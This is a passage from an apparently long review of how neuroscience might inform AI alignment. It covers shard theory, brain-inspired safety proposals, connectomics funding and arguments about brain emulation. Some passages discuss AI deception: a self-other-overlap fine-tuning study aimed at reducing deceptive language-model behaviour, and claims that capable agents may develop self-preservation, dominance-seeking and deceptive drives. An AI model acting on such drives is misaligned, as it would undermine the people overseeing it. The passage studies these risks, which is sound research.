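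Pessimists often compare AI training with evolution instead. Evolution selected people for having descendants but produced people who use contraception. Quintin Pope considers this a bad analogy. When he appeared on the AI alignment podcast AXRP (2023), the host introduced shard theory as a perspective that focuses on what AI training has in common with learning in a human lifetime.

Alex Turner adds that evolution faced the same problem as today's programmers, because the genome can't point to the concept of kindness in a brain that hasn't learned it yet. The genome could provide only crude rewards, such as pleasure at a smiling face, yet most people come to care about others in ways that go well beyond smiles. If crude rewards were enough to produce that concern, engineers may not need to define kindness exactly either.

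In shard theory, a shard is an influence on decisions that is formed by reinforcement and activated in certain situations. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Turner was a postdoc, gives the example of someone who sees a friend smile, which triggers their reward circuitry. The brain then strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke.

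A textbook rule for reinforcing actions makes this concrete. Suppose that when a friend looks sad, Ana tells a joke with probability p, and let θ be the log-odds of the joke, ln(p/(1 − p)). After she tells one, θ changes like this:

θ ← θ + α(R − b)(1 − p)

R is the reward she gets, b is the reward she usually gets in this situation, and α is the learning rate. Say p is 20%, a smile is worth 1, b is 0.2 and α is 1. One smile raises θ by 0.64, which takes the chance of a joke next time from 20% to 32%.

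In this rule, reward only sets the size of the change, so Turner doubts that trained agents must come to want reward itself. If someone offered Ana an injection that would fix her friend's face in a grin, she might well refuse, because she has learned to care about the friend.

### What the human example leaves out

If Ana's reward circuitry gives no reward for smiles, R and b are both zero, θ doesn't change, and she won't become fond of anyone, however well she can learn. This is why Byrnes isn't reassured. An AGI that faithfully copied the cortex's learning rules and was rewarded for its bank balance would also form shards, but they would be about money.

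Shard theory explains how rewards turn into values, but the builder still has to choose the rewards. A shard theorist can reply that evolution's rewards were crude, so the choice may not need to be precise. Psychopathy is a reason not to rely on that, since some people with ordinary learning ability grow up in loving families and still feel little for others. The human example therefore supports copying the learning algorithm together with the right drives, but not publishing the algorithm alone. It also leaves open whether anyone can find and copy the reward signals behind compassion.

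The theory may also be incomplete as an account of people. The pseudonymous ErisApprentice (2024) compares it with research on human learning in *Shard Theory*. The theory's emphasis on context fits conditioning well, but it doesn't address top-down influences, which could make values less dependent on the situations that formed them. For example, someone who has enjoyed meat for thirty years may give it up after reading about factory farming, although nothing has ever rewarded them for refusing it. An AI that could change its values through reasoning might extend its kindness to strangers, but it might also decide to stop being kind.

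Even a perfect copy of a decent person might not be safe enough. Ali Minai, an engineer who wants AI to learn from natural intelligence, argues in *Position Paper* (2025) that the best anyone can hope for is "bounded alignment", meaning behaviour that is almost always acceptable to almost everyone it affects. He expects no more of AGI than of well-behaved humans and trained animals. In his account, any generally intelligent agent needs drives rooted in self-preservation, which give rise to others, including dominance-seeking. The creativity and autonomy that make the agent useful also enable it to deceive, and lifelong learning could erode its initial good behaviour.

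Behaving acceptably "almost always" is a reasonable standard for a neighbour but a less comforting one for software that people can copy. If an agent behaves acceptably in 99.99% of its decisions, a million copies each making a hundred decisions a day would still behave unacceptably 10,000 times a day in total. People also behave decently among others who have roughly equal power and can stop them, and a superintelligent AI would not be in that position.

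### Eight proposals for using the brain

Unlike the argument from human existence, a second argument doesn't require anyone to build a brain-like agent, because engineers can borrow particular safety techniques from the brain. The most thorough survey of these techniques is *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), by Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, including Marblestone and Zador. They acknowledge that people wage war and favour their own group, so they want to copy selected properties of the brain rather than the whole human being.

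The survey began with seven proposals, and a revision in 2025 added an eighth, training AI in stages that follow evolution.

| Proposal | Safety problem | Bottleneck the authors admit | What it would produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy how the senses process information | Tiny changes to an image can fool a vision system | Few recordings show how brains respond to such images | Components for any AI |
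| Model brain, body and behaviour from recordings | AI lacks human caution and values | Nobody knows whether brain data would steer the model towards safe behaviour | A brain-like agent |
| Simulate the brain's cells and wiring | AI lacks human caution and values | Wiring maps are expensive and leave out learning rules | A brain emulation |
| Build cognitive architectures from psychology | Engineers can't state formally what "safe" means or check each part | Data, computing power and new programming languages | A modular agent |
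| Fine-tune AI on brain data | Behaviour can hide intentions and moral judgements | Brain data has to offer more for the money than behavioural data | Adjusted versions of today's models |
| Train AI in stages that follow evolution | AI makes mistakes no animal would make and balances goals badly | No validated sequence of tasks | A brain-like agent |
| Infer the brain's reward and loss functions | Programmers can't write down human goals | Different functions fit the same brain data | Training goals for any learner |
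| Study AI with neuroscience methods | Nobody can fully explain what a network computes | Many methods solve problems specific to noisy recordings | Tools for today's models |

Time is a bottleneck for nearly all of them. Mineault and colleagues estimate that the number of neurons researchers can record at once doubles every 5.2 years with electrodes and every 1.6 years with imaging. The computing power used for AI doubles every six to ten months. Wiring maps may get cheaper quickly. In *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, Marblestone and Payne expect that a connectome once projected to cost a billion dollars could soon cost about $30 million. But a map of the wiring would still not contain the learning rules.

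Zador proposes training AI in stages that follow evolution, starting with movement and basic perception, then predators and prey, and then cooperation and tool use. He illustrates the advantage with a search through 20 yes-or-no choices, which has about a million possible paths. Four known waypoints would divide it into five searches of 16 paths each, or 80 in total. Dogs learn to read people partly because the two species share social and emotional circuits, and Zador hopes that an AI that had gone through similar stages might be similarly easy to align, which he calls "AI domestication".

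Wolves weaken the comparison with dogs. They went through the same half-billion years of evolution and have much the same circuits, but they don't make safe pets. Dogs are different because people bred the tame ones over many generations. A curriculum that included predators would reward stalking and deception before cooperation. The search example also assumes that someone already knows the waypoints, but nobody knows which ones lead to kindness.

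The proposal to infer the brain's reward function is closest to Byrnes's, which is for researchers to work out humans' innate social drives and install edited versions in an AGI. Mineault and colleagues point out that many human rewards are homeostatic: they shrink as the need is met. Water, for example, is very rewarding to a thirsty person but only slightly rewarding after the third glass. They suggest that an AI with such drives would lose interest in making paperclips long before it turned the planet into them.

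Homeostatic drives might remove the motive for unlimited production, but not the motive for control. A full battery completely satisfies the drive of Byrnes's robot, but the robot still secures its own power supply to make sure its battery will be full tomorrow.

Inferring the right function from brain recordings is also hard. One study in the survey compared a language model trained to predict the next word with another trained to translate German into English. The two models were equally good at predicting the brain activity of English speakers who knew no German as they listened to podcasts. A good match to brain activity therefore doesn't reveal what the brain is optimising. The survey also finds that scores on a public benchmark of how well vision models match brain recordings have hardly moved in six years, while scores on most AI benchmarks have risen quickly.

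### What brain data has added to AI

Vision provides the longest record of experiments. In one that Mineault and colleagues review, researchers recorded about 8,000 neurons in the visual cortex of mice that were looking at 5,100 images. They then trained a standard image classifier with an extra term in its loss:

L = L(classification) + λ × D(S_network, S_brain)

S is a table of how similar the responses to each pair of images are, D is the mismatch between the network's table and the mice's, and λ sets how much the mismatch counts. The network had to label the images correctly and also respond similarly to the same pairs of images as the mice did. Its accuracy on test images with added noise was 22.5% higher than an ordinary network's. A similar experiment used 188 neurons from the temporal cortex of macaques and raised accuracy by 20.9% on images altered to fool the network.

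These experiments used ordinary networks for comparison, but engineers already have a strong defence called adversarial training, in which a network practises on images designed to fool it. Mineault and colleagues later compared adversarial training with copying the brain in a simulation, using a robust network as a stand-in for the brain. A student network trained with neither method was right 45% of the time under attack. Copying the robust network's internal similarities raised this to 62%, but adversarial training raised it to 68%. Using both added at most one further point, which developers could also gain by roughly doubling their computing power. In a second simulation, the benefit of copying shrank and then vanished as the researchers added noise to the signals, and real brain recordings are noisy. Mineault and colleagues conclude that brain data has only a narrow direct path to making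 AI more robust.

A more robust vision system is also more capable. The same robustness that makes a self-driving car less likely to hit someone also makes a weapon harder to fool. Mineault and colleagues say they prefer techniques that improve safety without greatly increasing capability, but the two are hard to separate in vision. In another experiment they describe, researchers fine-tuned three families of speech models on brain scans of people listening to stories. The models got better at recognising speech and at other tasks that depend on meaning. A different group fine-tuned language models on scans of people making moral decisions and found no effect, perhaps because it had too little data. So far brain data has improved skills but not values, though two studies are too few to establish a pattern.

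Behavioural data is also cheaper to collect than brain scans. Speech carries about 39 bits of information per second, and estimates for other kinds of behaviour are around 10. The best text decoding from brain scans in the survey reaches about 7 bits per second. Scanning people makes sense mainly when it can reveal something that their behaviour doesn't, such as an intention to deceive.

A different experiment borrows an idea from neuroscience and uses no brain data at all. Some brain regions respond in similar ways when a person is in pain and when they watch someone else in pain, and many neuroscientists connect this overlap with empathy. *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (2024) applies the idea to deception in language models. The researchers run the model on a prompt about itself and record its internal activations, then do the same with a matching prompt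 about someone else. They adjust the model's parameters to reduce this quantity:

D(A_self, A_other)

A_self and A_other are the two sets of activations, and D measures how much they differ. To deceive someone, a model has to handle the other party's beliefs differently from its own, so reducing D should make deception harder. The researchers fine-tuned three models with five random seeds each, which took about 65 minutes in total. They tested each resulting version on 250 examples of a scenario designed to bring out deception, and the fine-tuned models deceived much less often.

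Success on one type of scenario is weak evidence of how a model would behave while pursuing a long project. Taking the method too far would also be undesirable, because a model that couldn't tell its own knowledge from a pupil's would be a bad Spanish tutor. Lying depends on the same distinction, so fine-tuning has to weaken it where it enables lying and keep it where it enables teaching. A planner that kept learning from reward might also rebuild the distinction if lying earned more reward.

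Because the method works on ordinary language models, it is good evidence that neuroscience can supply useful ideas, but it is not evidence for building a brain-like agent. The same is true of the vision and speech experiments, in which researchers added brain data to standard networks without changing the rest of the design.

### Separate parts and easier inspection

Byrnes and his critics both suggest that safety depends on reading an agent's plans. If so, it would help to know where in the machine to find them. *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI* (Rao, Sathish and colleagues, 2025) proposes an AI with a separate world model, a policy network that chooses actions and an episodic memory that stores important events. The world model and the policy network repeat at several levels, so that "go to the grocery store" at the top becomes "walk to the garage" lower down and single movements at the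 bottom.

A language model mixes all this in one network and one stream of text. With separate parts, an inspector could check what the world model predicted an action would cause, and then whether the policy chose that action anyway. This would make it easier to catch an agent that took an action it expected to hurt someone. Mineault and colleagues make a similar case for architectures based on psychology, where engineers could test each module separately.

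Brains may even be readable one neuron at a time. In *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, Whittington and Dorrell (2026) trace this to the facts that neurons can't fire at a negative rate and that firing uses energy. Suppose two neurons have to represent two quantities, x and y, each spread evenly and independently between −1 and 1. Each neuron needs a baseline rate high enough to keep its firing rate from going below zero. If one neuron represents x and the other y, each needs a baseline of 1, and their average rates add up to 2. The neurons could carry the same information by representing the mixtures (x + y)/√2 and (x − y)/√2 instead. But each mixture can fall as low as −√2, so the average total rises to 2√2, or about 2.8, which uses more energy.

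Mixing therefore requires 41% more activity, so an energy-saving brain has a reason to give each quantity its own neuron. A researcher can then work out what that neuron stands for by recording from it. By contrast, between 0 and 35% of units in language models have a single clear meaning, according to estimates in the survey by Mineault and colleagues.

The saving depends on x and y sometimes being extreme at the same time. If they never are, the mixtures need a lower baseline, so keeping the quantities apart saves less. Whittington and Dorrell say their thesis is a long way from proven, especially for vision, where nobody knows what algorithm the brain uses. The workshop report *NeuroAI and Beyond* still lists as an open question how much AI needs to separate language from reasoning.

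Dividing the system cleanly into modules would help an inspector by narrowing the search, but it wouldn't solve Byrnes's problem of ten million unlabelled concepts. Those concepts would all be inside the world model, and the inspector would still have to work out what they meant. A separate policy network could be just as hard to interpret.

The more serious difficulty is that the extra modules would supply most of the components of the planning agent that worries Byrnes. Rao and colleagues want to give AI a policy that acts on the world, a long-term planner and a memory that it writes for itself. They also suggest a "sleep" phase, in which the system would replay recombined memories and retrain on them. Each retraining might leave the agent different from the one that inspectors had approved.

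Rao and colleagues present these additions partly as fixes for language models' weaknesses, such as poor performance on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles. That example is out of date, because language models scored very low on the test when it came out in 2025 but then improved quickly. If language models can overcome such weaknesses without a brain-like design, the case for adding the new modules has to rest more heavily on safety, and there is little evidence that the modules would make models safer.

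The energy argument doesn't require any of those modules. Whittington and Dorrell note that the same two constraints, non-negative activity and a limit on energy use, also make artificial networks easier to interpret. An engineer could impose both on a language model without giving it drives, a long-term planner or its own memory.

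## The case for studying the brain's drives before its learning algorithms

Byrnes fears brain-like AGI, and Marblestone wants AI safety to draw more on neuroscience, but they agree that an agent with the cortex's learning ability and no social drives would have no reason to care about people. If they are right, a blanket policy for or against brain research makes little sense. Byrnes instead wants researchers to work out first how the hypothalamus and brainstem generate human motives, and to leave the details of how the cortex learns until much later.

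### The argument about order

Byrnes (2023), in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, compares what people could do with each kind of knowledge. ("X-risk" means existential risk, such as human extinction.) He thinks the learning algorithms of the cortex, striatum and cerebellum account for most of human intelligence, and he expects that people would start building superhuman AGI almost immediately once anyone understood them. The circuits of the hypothalamus and brainstem add much less to intelligence, but some of them produce the social instincts. A programmer who understood those circuits would have some idea what to write in the reward function of an agent meant to care about people.

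If researchers understand the brain's learning algorithms before its drives, companies will be running powerful learners, and programmers who want to make them compassionate won't know how. Understanding the drives first would give programmers that knowledge by the time the learners arrive. Byrnes would like researchers to understand the drives a very long time before the learning algorithms.

Suppose, for illustration, that researchers will understand the brain's learning algorithms in 2040 and its social drives in 2050. For ten years, people could build a capable agent but couldn't make it kind. A grant that brought the understanding of the drives forward by three years would cut this dangerous period to seven years, while one that did the same for the learning algorithms would lengthen it to thirteen. A grant to neuroscience in general might bring both forward by three years. The dangerous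 period would still last ten years, but it would begin in 2037. Byrnes would also count this as a loss, because alignment researchers would have three fewer years to prepare.

*Conclusion: Open problems, how to help, AMA* (revised 2026), the last part of Byrnes's introductory series, turns this argument into ratings of research projects for funders and researchers. It gives five stars out of five to reverse-engineering human social instincts and minus five to working out the details of the brain's learning algorithms. Checking whether his own account of the brain is correct gets only three, partly because some of that work would come uncomfortably close to working out those algorithms.

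Byrnes thinks neuroscience is proceeding in the wrong order. He writes that almost all the best researchers with a talent for algorithms study the cortex, striatum and cerebellum, and look at the brainstem only in the few places where reward signals enter the learning system. His impression is that neuroscientists have written many thousands of papers on how a reward changes the learner, and practically none directly on the question he wants answered, which is how the brain computes the reward.

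That impression isn't based on a count, and it may be a little harsh. Marblestone mentions in Asterisk that a Harvard laboratory identified hypothalamic circuits behind something like loneliness in mice, and that a Caltech laboratory found a circuit controlling when mice mate. But Byrnes is asking for the reward to be stated as a function that a programmer could write, and finding the neurons is still some way from that.

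An extra researcher is usually most useful in a field where almost no one works. But Byrnes also believes that the cortex is the easier part of the brain to understand, because its structure is uniform. If he is right, moving a few grants may not change which part people understand first.

### Two ways for a brain region to grow

Cell counts give some support to the claim that the cortex is easier. Chen and Macosko express the difference between the two subsystems as a pair of scaling laws. If N is the number of neurons in a region and T is the number of distinct neuron types, then roughly:

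T = c × Nᵇ

The exponent b is below 1 in learning regions, so the number of types grows more slowly than the number of neurons, and above 1 in steering regions, where it grows faster. If the exponents were 0.2 and 1.2, values chosen only for illustration, a learning region with 100 times as many neurons as another would have about 2.5 times as many types. The same difference in size between two steering regions would give about 250 times as many.

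The human cortex illustrates the low exponent. It doubled in size relative to the chimpanzee's in about six million years, mostly by producing more of the same units. Swallowing helps explain the high exponent. A brainstem circuit must activate dozens of head muscles in the right order while monitoring breathing, so that food doesn't enter the airway. Chen and Macosko estimate that the steering subsystem runs hundreds of behaviours like this, each with its own inputs and timing.

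Learning about the drives first is a discouraging prospect because a discovery about swallowing doesn't help explain parental care, whereas a discovery about one patch of cortex may apply to most of the rest. Chen and Macosko conclude that researchers will have to characterise thousands of cell types individually. Most of those types are also rare, and Chen and Macosko point out that a disease could kill 30% of a population of a few thousand neurons without conventional counting methods detecting the loss.

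The counts look solid, but it is unclear how far they support Byrnes's picture of the brain. Hongkui Zeng, who worked on one of the mouse atlases, told The Scientist that the team had assumed other regions would resemble the cortex and found them very different. But the types are defined by gene activity, and a region's variety of specialised cells could have more to do with breathing, swallowing and temperature control than with motives. Nobody knows how much of the variety is related to caring about others.

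Stimulation experiments provide more direct evidence. Chen and Macosko cite studies in which researchers activated particular groups of steering cells in rodents and produced thirst, itch, nausea and an experience of social isolation. They also cite case studies of people who felt despair or shame, or became extremely generous, when doctors stimulated their midbrain or hypothalamus. These cases suggest that the steering subsystem handles more than bodily needs, although a few patients can't show how generosity normally arises.

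### Why a wiring map would help one part more

Byrnes is enthusiastic about connectomics, the mapping of the brain's wiring, because he expects it to help much more with understanding the brain's drives than with understanding its learning algorithms.

The connections in an adult cortex are mostly the result of learning. Someone with a language model's parameters would have billions of numbers shaped by its training text, but would still have to guess the training procedure. Byrnes argues that a map of the cortex similarly records mainly what one animal learned and gives only indirect information about how it learned. He adds that neuroscientists have probably already written hundreds of thousands of papers on the structure of the cortex, so one more source of data wouldn't change much.

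On his account, evolution directly set most of the wiring in the hypothalamus and brainstem, so a map would show the innate circuits themselves. Researchers have already traced the hunger circuits in detail because they are relevant to obesity. Few have studied the hundreds of other circuits that are not linked to a well-known disease. A cheap whole-brain map would cover all of them at once.

Byrnes doesn't think the wiring would be enough. People would still have to interpret it and run follow-up experiments. He would also like the maps to mark neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that can act on cells some distance away, and the receptors that detect them. Jain and Lichtman, two connectomics researchers, note in their review *From Pixels to Minds* (2026) that substances such as dopamine and serotonin can change how a whole circuit behaves without visibly changing its wiring. This limitation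 is a particular problem for a plan based on the hypothalamus and brainstem, since Chen and Macosko note that dozens of neuropeptide systems often originate in steering cells.

The roundworm *C. elegans* has only about 300 neurons, and researchers have had its complete wiring diagram for decades. Yet Jain and Lichtman write that a full synthesis of its genes, development, wiring and behaviour has been elusive. They attribute this to evolution, which builds up odd fixes that people find hard to reverse-engineer. On Chen and Macosko's account, the steering subsystem is made of such fixes, so it may be hard to understand too.

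### A proposal to map five brains

Marblestone and Payne have proposed a budget for mapping the brain's drives. They want the US Congress to give the National Science Foundation an extra $30 million a year for five years, or $150 million in total, to create a Comparative Brain Connectome Initiative. About $50 million would go to microscopes, robots and data storage, and the rest to staff, supplies and computing.

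The initiative would map five brains from small mammals with contrasting social lives: a male and a female laboratory mouse, a prairie vole, a tree shrew and a naked mole-rat. Prairie voles form lasting pairs, tree shrews are highly territorial, and naked mole-rats live in cooperative colonies. A circuit found in the vole but not in the mouse would be a candidate explanation for the vole's attachment to its mate. Marblestone and Payne hope such comparisons will give AI developers a reference design for motivation.

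Most connectomics relies on electron microscopes and extremely thin slices of tissue. The initiative would instead use light microscopes, which are faster but can't normally distinguish very fine structures. Technicians would therefore make thick slabs of tissue swell until the details were large enough to see. They would also label the neurons with molecular barcodes, so that software could recognise the same cell in different places. They would check some of the results with an electron microscope.

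The timetable is ambitious. In its first year, the team would set up the equipment and release images of about 10 cubic millimetres of tissue. By the end of the second year, it would finish a whole male mouse brain, about 500 cubic millimetres. It would spend the third year on labelling reward circuits, the fourth on the other species, and the fifth on completing the data and opening the facility to outside users.

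Existing maps show how large a step this would be. Princeton University (2025) describes a map of one cubic millimetre of mouse brain, including part of the visual cortex, with tens of thousands of neurons and more than half a billion connections. According to NIH's *Scientists map unprecedented detail of connections and visual perception*, the project, called MICrONS, took more than seven years and involved more than 150 scientists. One cubic millimetre is about 0.2% of a mouse brain. The Allen Institute, a research centre in Seattle, has a project to map 10 cubic millimetres, or about 2%.

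Complete maps exist only for much smaller animals. *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) presents the latest, which covers the brain and the rest of the central nervous system of a male fruit fly. Jain and Lichtman note that researchers have mapped pieces of human cortex that amount to a millionth of the brain.

Marblestone and Payne rely on newer methods to close the gap. Payne runs E11 Bio, a non-profit developing the barcoding technique, and Marblestone co-founded the organisation that launched E11 Bio. They know the newer methods well, but they also have an obvious interest in the technique's success. Jain and Lichtman call tissue expansion especially exciting because it makes cell types easy to label, but they write that electron microscopy has been the most successful method so far.

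The initiative's annual budget would be small for a national science project but large for this part of AI safety. The conclusion of Byrnes's series cites an estimate that the world spends about $150 million a year on AGI safety, and adds that technical work unrelated to language models probably gets well under 1% of that. The initiative's budget would be more than twenty times that smaller amount. This helps explain why its supporters also promise benefits for medicine and energy-efficient chips.

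Even if the initiative kept to its timetable, it wouldn't map a human brain. Byrnes is seriously concerned that human social drives differ in important ways even from those of chimpanzees, let alone mice. A vole's bond with one mate, or a mole-rat's cooperation with its own colony, also differs greatly from concern for strangers. In 2023, Byrnes thought it was "not crazy" to hope for maps of whole primate brains in the 2020s and human ones in the 2030s. A software engineer at Princeton's connectomics laboratory replied that mapping even a mouse brain in about a decade was somewhat optimistic. Zimmer (2025) reported in the *New York Times* that, according to one scientist on the MICrONS project, researchers were starting to overcome some barriers to mapping a whole mouse brain, but the human brain, about a thousand times bigger, was out of reach for now.

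In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, Byrnes (2026) expects superintelligent brain-like AGI in 5 to 25 years, though he wouldn't be surprised if it came earlier or later. On that timeline, mouse and vole brain maps could arrive in time to be useful, but human ones might not.

### Can people study the drives without the learner?

Byrnes describes the brain's learning algorithm and its reward function as more or less independent subjects. He points out that an experimenter studying how a rat learns from reward needs something the rat likes, such as cheese, and something it dislikes, such as an electric shock, but doesn't need to know why the rat likes or dislikes them. The example is correct, but it shows that people can study the learning algorithm without understanding the drives, which is the order Byrnes wants to avoid. His plan requires them to study the drives without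 finding out much about the learning algorithm.

Studying the drive first looks feasible for thirst, because the body's need for water doesn't depend on what an animal has learned, and researchers can find the cells that respond to it. Social rewards are more complicated. In a description of a talk for the Foresight Institute, Byrnes argues that the reward functions behind revenge or a sense of fairness must be far more convoluted than any he has seen in the literature. The innate circuits have to respond to concepts such as "friend", which the genome can't specify in advance.

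Songbirds, which Marblestone discusses in Asterisk, are a good example. A young bird memorises the song of an older one, then practises it thousands of times. Some of its dopamine neurons signal whether each note comes closer to or further from the memorised song. When the bird sings to a mate, the same circuits suppress this error signal. A researcher who mapped only the innate part of the system might discover the bird's drive to match a song, but not the song itself or the comparison between memory and performance that produces the reward.

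To explain how innate circuits use learned concepts, Byrnes proposes "Thought Assessors", circuits that learn to predict from an animal's thoughts how its Steering Subsystem is about to respond. A thought about a friend can then come to trigger a reaction that originally required seeing a face. Byrnes expects these circuits to be mainly in the striatum and nearby areas, which belong to the Learning Subsystem, so understanding compassion in detail will require studying some of that subsystem too.

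Research on the steering subsystem can also produce knowledge about learning. The locus coeruleus is a small group of cells in the brainstem that sends fibres across much of the brain. The Allen Institute mapped individual neurons there and, in *out of the blue – and into the rest of the brain*, presented the work as new insight into how the brain learns. Byrnes could fairly answer that this is one of the few places where the steering subsystem connects directly to the learner, and that a circuit for parental care would reveal much less about learning. But a funder would have to judge each project individually rather than by brain region.

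An engineer could put a simple drive, such as thirst, into almost any reinforcement learning agent. A social drive that takes its input from Thought Assessors would need a learner with something similar. Even if researchers described such a drive completely, they could test it only on weaker substitutes until brain-like learners exist. Those tests would still be worth running. Byrnes gives four stars to research on designing reward functions, which he thinks lacks the concepts needed to explain how human social instincts work at all. However, a test on a weak agent might be misleading, as it was for the Spanish tutor.

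### Would better maps speed up work on the cortex?

Byrnes predicts that cortical maps will be only slightly useful to AI developers, but some well-informed people have expected otherwise, including at least one major funder. The US intelligence community's research agency paid for much of MICrONS under a programme called Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks, a name that makes clear the funders hoped the work would advance AI. Their hope isn't evidence that it did, and neuroscientists still don't know the rule by which real synapses learn.

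His argument also applies best to a single map of one adult animal. The MICrONS researchers recorded neurons while the mouse watched short videos, then mapped the same tissue, so they could compare a cell's activity with its connections. Jain and Lichtman look forward to comparing maps of animals at different ages and with different training. A guess about a network's learning rule is much easier to test if a researcher knows the training data and has the network's parameters from before and after training. Mapping destroys the brain, so researchers can't map the same animal before and after training, but maps of many similar animals would partly make up for this.

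Cheaper mapping makes such comparisons affordable, and it is a central aim of the Marblestone and Payne proposal. Once the equipment exists, each additional brain costs less to map. All the data would be public, and each whole-brain map would include the cortex as well as the hypothalamus. Marblestone and Payne count graduate training in brain-inspired AI engineering among the benefits.

Suppose better maps let researchers understand the drives in 2046 instead of 2050, and the learner in 2039 instead of 2040. The dangerous period would shrink from ten years to seven but start a year sooner, and Byrnes would probably accept that trade. If the maps brought both dates forward by four years, he would have no reason to welcome them. Nobody has measured either effect, so the case for connectomics currently depends on a plausible argument about what adult wiring contains.

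### Drives can also make a learner more capable

The case for studying the brain's drives first depends on the assumption that knowledge of them mostly improves safety. Marblestone supports research on drives, but his article gives a reason to doubt that assumption. He divides modern AI into architectures, learning rules and training signals, and thinks AI researchers have largely mastered the first two. He expects neuroscience to offer more surprises about training signals, the rewards and other measures of success that a system learns from.

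If he is right about learning rules, delaying research on the cortex gains little time, because AI developers already have most of what they would get from it. Byrnes disagrees because he thinks the brain runs a version of model-based reinforcement learning that nobody has invented yet, and that its details are well worth withholding.

If Marblestone is right about training signals, some discoveries about the steering subsystem would make AI more capable as well as easier to align. Infants pay special attention to faces and voices, and young animals find play and exploration rewarding, long before any of this is useful to them. Such rewards help explain how children learn so much from so little experience, and AI companies would want to copy them. Byrnes himself thinks some of them may be necessary for intelligence. A cautious funder could therefore support work on the circuits for bonding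 and parental care but not on those for curiosity, though a public map of the whole brain would include both.

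## The case that brain emulation research does more harm than good

Byrnes judges a brain-mapping project by what it would help people understand. A broader argument opposes whole brain emulation as a research goal. Many people who worry about AI have seen emulation as the safest route to general intelligence, because a program that reproduced a decent person's brain would presumably share that person's values. The argument against it is that hardly anyone who tries to build such a program will finish, and their unfinished work will help others build something much less human.

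### An old hope and an old worry

The hope goes back at least to 2009, when the vast majority of participants in an informal workshop poll thought emulation would make the arrival of AGI safer. Anna Salamon reports the poll in *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?* and gives some reasons. People could use existing knowledge of psychology to choose whom to emulate. Emulations could also run fast and in many copies, which would help them monitor the less humanlike AGIs that came later. In a 2011 talk on her work with Carl Shulman, *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, Salamon said emulation was "not a stable resting point" but might help people build safe AI. Researchers discussed the idea again at a two-day workshop after that year's Singularity Summit. Byrnes cites the workshop's report as an example of the traditional view among people worried about AI,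 himself included, that getting emulation before AGI would be desirable but isn't realistic.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who had co-written a roadmap for brain emulation in 2008, worried in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) that work on emulation could first produce neuromorphic AI, meaning AI built from half-understood brain mechanisms. That year he wrote in The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* that emulation efforts would "probably spill over into neuromorphic AI" before they produced even a distorted, "human-ish" mind. 80,000 Hours' careers advice page *Whole brain emulation* lists the same danger among the reasons that working on emulation might do harm.

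Others still wanted to speed up emulation. In May 2024, the Foresight Institute hosted about sixty people in Berkeley to discuss approaches that might be ready before AGI. Naveen Rao's *Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* (2024) calls emulation a promising route to "human-aligned software intelligence". The participant list includes Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who argued two years later that emulation research is harmful by default.

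### Why the parts come before the whole

Benson-Tilsen (2026), in *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, does not object to a finished emulation, by which he means a program that behaves truly as a human would, even over long periods. An emulated person could make themselves more intelligent and then find a way to stop AGI from killing everyone. They might damage their own values in the process or be corrupted by power, but he thinks the danger from AGI justifies the risk.

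He objects to what researchers would produce first. He calls anything that reproduces some of what makes human brains powerful a partial brain emulation. An accurate long-term model of a single neuron would count, and he also counts the tools and knowledge needed to make one. A project could avoid this stage only if it learned almost nothing about the brain for years and then learned everything at once. But some parts of the brain are much easier to reach, record or model than others. Electrical signals take milliseconds, for example, while changes in a cell's gene activity can take hours or days to affect how it behaves. So researchers will understand some of these processes well while others are still out of reach.

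AI developers could use parts of a brain emulation without waiting for the rest. One company that might is Flourish, the subject of *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (Deutscher, 2026). Benson-Tilsen quotes a Flourish neuroscientist who wants to collect data to help discover the brain's "core algorithm", and says that another group, Astera Neuro, has a similar plan and similar funding. If an emulation project published a working model of a mouse's cortex, a company could enlarge it and train it on whatever was profitable, but would have no reason to add the circuits that make a mouse look after its young.

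Benson-Tilsen thinks AI safety research has already gone wrong in this way. In his view, the researchers who studied how intelligence works and published their ideas sped up AI without finding out how to align it. He includes his own work in this, and now thinks he and his colleagues probably shouldn't have published their paper on logical induction.

Benson-Tilsen's impression is that few ideas have passed from brain research into AI, which he attributes to how little anyone has managed to emulate so far. He may be right, but his argument then depends on a prediction that more ideas will pass into AI as emulation improves.

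### The curve and what it would take to break even

Benson-Tilsen argues that brain emulation research is harmful by default, because he expects most projects that make real progress to stop partway, when the work does more harm than good. His argument implies that early work has almost no effect, since a crude model of a few cells is no use to an AI company. It also implies that the research becomes harmful as parts of the emulation become useful to these companies, and that the benefit to humanity rises steeply only when the emulation is nearly complete. He puts the harmful stretch at anywhere between 5% and 95% of the problems solved.

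The shape of the curve isn't enough to establish this, because a large enough benefit at the end could outweigh a probable loss on the way. Let p be the chance that a project finishes, and m the chance that it stalls after producing something useful to AI developers. Let q be the chance that, if it does finish, developers have already exploited its partial results. If those results raise the risk of extinction by h, and a finished emulation that arrives in time lowers it by V, the project reduces risk overall only if:

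p(1 − q)V > (m + pq)h

If p is 5% and m and q are both 50%, V has to be more than 21 times h. If the partial results add one percentage point to the risk of extinction, a finished emulation has to remove more than 21 points. Someone who thinks AGI will probably kill everyone might accept that bet. If the partial results add five points, the emulation has to remove more than 105 points, which is impossible. But if p were 50%, m 30% and q 20%, V would only have to exceed h.

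These numbers are invented, and Benson-Tilsen doesn't offer an estimate of this kind. His case depends most on p being small, which gets some support from the estimates of Schons, the physician who led the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. In his 2026 essay *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons gives the late 2040s as an optimistic date for a first human emulation, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. He adds that it could take 20 to 50 years longer and cost ten times as much. On Byrnes's timeline for brain-like AGI, an emulation project would probably still be unfinished when AGI arrived.

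### Filling the gaps with machine learning

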